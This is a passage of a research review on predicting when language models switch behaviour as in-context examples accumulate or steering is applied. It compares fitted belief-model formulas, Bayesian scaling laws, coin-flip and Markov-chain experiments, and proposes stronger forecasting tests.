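Most of the tests used yes-or-no questions about personas. In each one, the model had to say whether it would make a given statement, which expressed a trait or outlook such as narcissism or the view that life has no meaning. Every example in the prompt gave the answer that matched that trait or outlook.

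For each of five personas, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues tested all 725 combinations of 29 steering strengths and 25 prompt lengths, which ranged from 0 to 128 examples. For each combination, they averaged the model's probability of the matching answer over 100 random prompts. They then fitted the four parameters separately for each model and persona.

To check the fit, they held out two or three neighbouring steering strengths at a time, fitted the formula to the rest, and predicted the held-out results. The table gives the correlations between these predictions and the models' behaviour.

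| Model | All held-out averages | Midpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The formula also did well on Llama 3.1 70B, with a correlation of 0.98, although that model needed only a few examples to match a persona. The correlation was 0.96 for the flipped labels on financial news, a task in which the researchers rotated three labels. The lowest correlation was 0.87, for traits the model already tended to express, such as an interest in science.

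Steering followed the formula only at moderate strengths. When the researchers added too much of the vector, the answers drifted towards 50%, even after many examples.

### What the held-out data test

Even with a correlation of 0.98, a prediction can misplace the switch, because most of an S-shaped curve lies near 0 or 1 and the prediction can get those parts right. If we keep b and α from the invented case but lower γ so that the midpoint moves from 16 to 24, the old and new unsteered curves still have a correlation of 0.97 over the same 25 prompt lengths. The correlations for the midpoints are therefore better evidence, though an error that shifted every midpoint by the same amount would not lower them.

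The larger problem is that the researchers held out some steering strengths but never the longer prompts. When the formula predicted a midpoint, it had already been fitted to data from before and after the switch at nearby strengths, most of which were only 0.1 apart.

Such a prediction hardly needs a theory, because averaging nearby midpoints can give almost the same answer. Suppose the missing strengths in the invented case are 0, 0.1 and 0.2. For a strength of 0.1, the formula gives a midpoint of 14.95 examples. Averaging the midpoints at the two nearest remaining strengths, −0.1 and 0.3, gives 15.02. The cross-validation is good evidence that steering and examples combine in a regular way, but it doesn't test whether a switch can be predicted from short prompts.

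### Forecasting from short prompts

Forecasting is much harder because different curves can start out nearly the same. Changing the invented parameters to γ = 1.6 and α = 0.6 moves the midpoint from 16 examples to 27, but the two curves differ by at most one percentage point from zero to four examples. An experimenter who stopped at four examples would need very precise averages to tell them apart.

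Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tested forecasts on small models. They trained transformers from scratch on symbols from five random processes, then gave each model a series of short sequences from one process. The probability that the model assigned to the correct symbol rose with the number of sequences. They fitted several formulas to the first 5% of each curve and used them to predict the other 95%.

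Their own formula is a Bayesian average over two possibilities, the right process and the wrong ones:

probability = w · P⁺ + (1 − w) · P⁻

log [w/(1 − w)] = log(ρ⁺/ρ⁻) + Kn · log(P⁺/P⁻)

P⁺ and P⁻ are the probabilities of the correct symbol under the right and wrong processes, ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are the prior probabilities of those processes, n is the number of examples, and K adjusts how much each example counts. In this model, the log odds grow in proportion to n, without the belief model's discount.

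The errors below are percentages of the average probability.

| Formula | Error when fitted to the whole curve | Error when forecasting from the first 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, 16 parameters | 2.8% | 4.9% |
| Power law | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Logistic curve | 2.7% | 8.1% |
| Bounded power law | 2.7% | 11.4% |
| Bayesian, 31 parameters | 2.7% | 18.2% |

All five formulas fit about equally well, but their forecasts differ greatly. The 31-parameter formula had one of the best fits and the worst forecast, which is a good reason not to judge the belief model's forecasts by its fit. The smaller Bayesian formula's success is encouraging, but these transformers had to recognize one of five familiar processes rather than abandon a familiar task for a new one.

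Arora and colleagues also fitted their formulas to seven Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 405 billion weights. The four main formulas had average errors between 16% and 17%, and most of the differences between them were not statistically significant. We therefore can't tell from the shape of the curve whether these models weigh evidence in a Bayesian way.

### From random flips to a repeated pattern

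Another approach is to calculate when the model switches using the task itself, without fitting a curve first. Sequences of coin flips are simple enough for this. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-3.5 models repeated patterns such as heads, tails, tails. The prompt said the flips might come from a fair coin or from a non-random algorithm, and the model had to continue the sequence.

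After a few flips, the model produced output that looked random but wasn't. In related tests, GPT-3.5 avoided long runs of heads or tails, as people do when they try to imitate a coin. With more flips in the prompt, one version of GPT-3.5 switched sharply to repeating the pattern. The researchers measured this by adding up the probabilities of the six-flip continuations that fitted the pattern. Only three of the 64 possible continuations did, so a fair coin would score about 5%, while the model's score rose to nearly 100%. An older version changed more gradually on longer patterns and didn't get as close to 100%.

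In a second test, the model had to say whether the flips came from a random process. Its answer changed rapidly from "random" to "non-random" for all nine patterns, but the number of flips before the change varied by pattern.

Bigelow and colleagues take the sharp changes as evidence that the model selects a single explanation instead of averaging over several. But averaging can also produce abrupt changes, as explained earlier. Here, each flip that fits the pattern doubles the odds of the pattern over a fair coin, so the pattern's weight in the average rises from 10% to 90% in six or seven flips.

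The paper's theory also suggests when the model should switch. A fair coin produces any particular sequence of N flips with probability 2^(−N). If the shortest program that generates the pattern is K bits long, the theory gives the non-random explanation a probability of 2^(−K). With equal prior odds, these probabilities are equal when N = K, so each extra bit of complexity should delay the switch by one flip.

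Bigelow and colleagues observed the switching points but didn't predict them from this rule. To do so, they would have to choose a programming language for measuring K, and the patterns that are simple in that language may not be the ones that are easy for GPT-3.5.

### Does complexity delay the switch?

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, added complexity to the belief model directly. They gave Llama 3.1 8B long lists of words produced by random walks on two graphs, a ring of 16 words and a four-by-four grid. Llama did well if it gave a high probability to the current word's neighbors on the graph.

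The researchers replaced the starting log odds b with b₀ − λC, where C is the number of bits needed to list the graph's connections. With 16 words, each connection takes four bits, so the ring needs 64 bits and the grid 96. The fitted λ was positive, and the model learned the ring after fewer words than the grid. When the researchers mixed the two walks, increasing the ring's share delayed the grid's midpoint.

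This is weak evidence for a complexity penalty. With only two graphs, b₀ and λ can reproduce any two starting values exactly, so the fit tests only whether λ is positive. A model that only copied earlier transitions might also do better on the ring. The chance of returning to the same word after two steps is 1/2 on the ring but averages 1/3 on the grid, so a walk on the ring repeats itself sooner. The researchers evaluated the formula on new walks, but these used the same graphs and mixtures as the fitted data. A third graph, with λ fixed in advance, would be a much better test.

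### Llama on Markov chains

Markov chains let us compare language models more directly with the small transformers, because we can calculate how much evidence each symbol provides. Park and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights on random ten-state chains, writing the states as digits separated by commas. When they didn't mention Markov chains in the prompt, the models' error was between that of unigram inference and that of bigram inference, and larger models did better. The 70B model improved considerably when they stated in the prompt that the sequence came from a Markov process.

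A model's error can fall between those of two rules even if the model neither combines them nor switches from one to the other. For example, a bigram rule that adds too much to every count could have the same error. Park and colleagues suggest fitting a weighted average of strategies to Llama's predictions, as they did for small transformers, but leave this to future work.

The prompt also makes forecasting harder. Describing the process in the prompt changes the model's predictions without adding any symbols from the chain, so a forecast based only on the number of symbols would miss this effect.

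### Equal answers, different responses to evidence

A model's current answer may not contain enough information to predict its next change. Suppose someone starts out thinking every bias of a coin is equally likely. After seeing one head in two flips, they will give heads a probability of 50%, and so will someone with the same starting belief who sees 20 heads in 40. If each then sees 12 heads in 16 more flips, the first person's estimate rises to 70% and the second's to 57%.

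In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models in this way. They gave the models either a record of 64 flips or a summary of the same counts, then added new flips. From the size of the change, they calculated how many new observations the earlier evidence was worth. For an ideal observer, this number is 64 in both cases. Across the models, it ranged from 20 to 53 for the record and from 9 to 151 for the summary. Larger models came no closer to 64. When the models first reasoned through the evidence and wrote down the counts, the range narrowed to between 58 and 67.

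In two models with 8 billion weights, including Llama 3.1 8B, steering could produce the same answer as a record of coin flips. Adding 16 new flips wiped out the effect of steering, but adding a neutral passage of similar length did not. This is hard to reconcile with the belief model, in which steering shifts the log odds by a constant amount. The experiments differ, though, because a coin's bias can take any value and the belief model allows only two possibilities. Even so, Li and colleagues' results suggest that anyone forecasting a switch should also measure how much a little new evidence moves the model's answer.

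### What a stronger test would look like

A direct test would be to fit the belief model only to prompts well short of the switch, predict the midpoint of the switch with a margin of error, and then add examples to check the prediction. The test should also fit rival curves to the same data and compare their predictions. The flipped-label task is a good candidate because the switch takes more examples, which leaves more data to fit beforehand.

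A harder test would be to predict the switch on a task not used for fitting. The belief model can't yet do this because its parameters are fitted to each task separately. With Markov chains, researchers could estimate Llama's prior and discount on some chains, calculate the evidence per symbol on others, and predict how much later Llama should start using bigrams when neighbouring symbols are less closely related.

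Forecasts for individual prompts would also help, because averages can hide abrupt switches here too. In the invented case, the average probability rises from 10% to 90% between about 6 and 30 examples. If individual prompts switched abruptly at different points in that range, the midpoint would be a poor predictor of when any one conversation would switch. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues note that their formula fits averages better than raw results.

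Internal measurements might give earlier warning of a switch, but only if they change before the answers do. In the graph experiment, the model's internal activity showed only part of the ring at 200 words, near the midpoint, and the whole ring was clear by 1,400. Kowalyshyn and colleagues' measure of this structure rose slightly, from 0.785 to 0.828, though a closer match to the graph would have lowered it. The circuit Wessel traced in Gemma may be more useful, because it was already present after one example and then grew stronger. Researchers could measure its strength after one to three examples, predict when it will outweigh the competing answer, and check the prediction on longer prompts.
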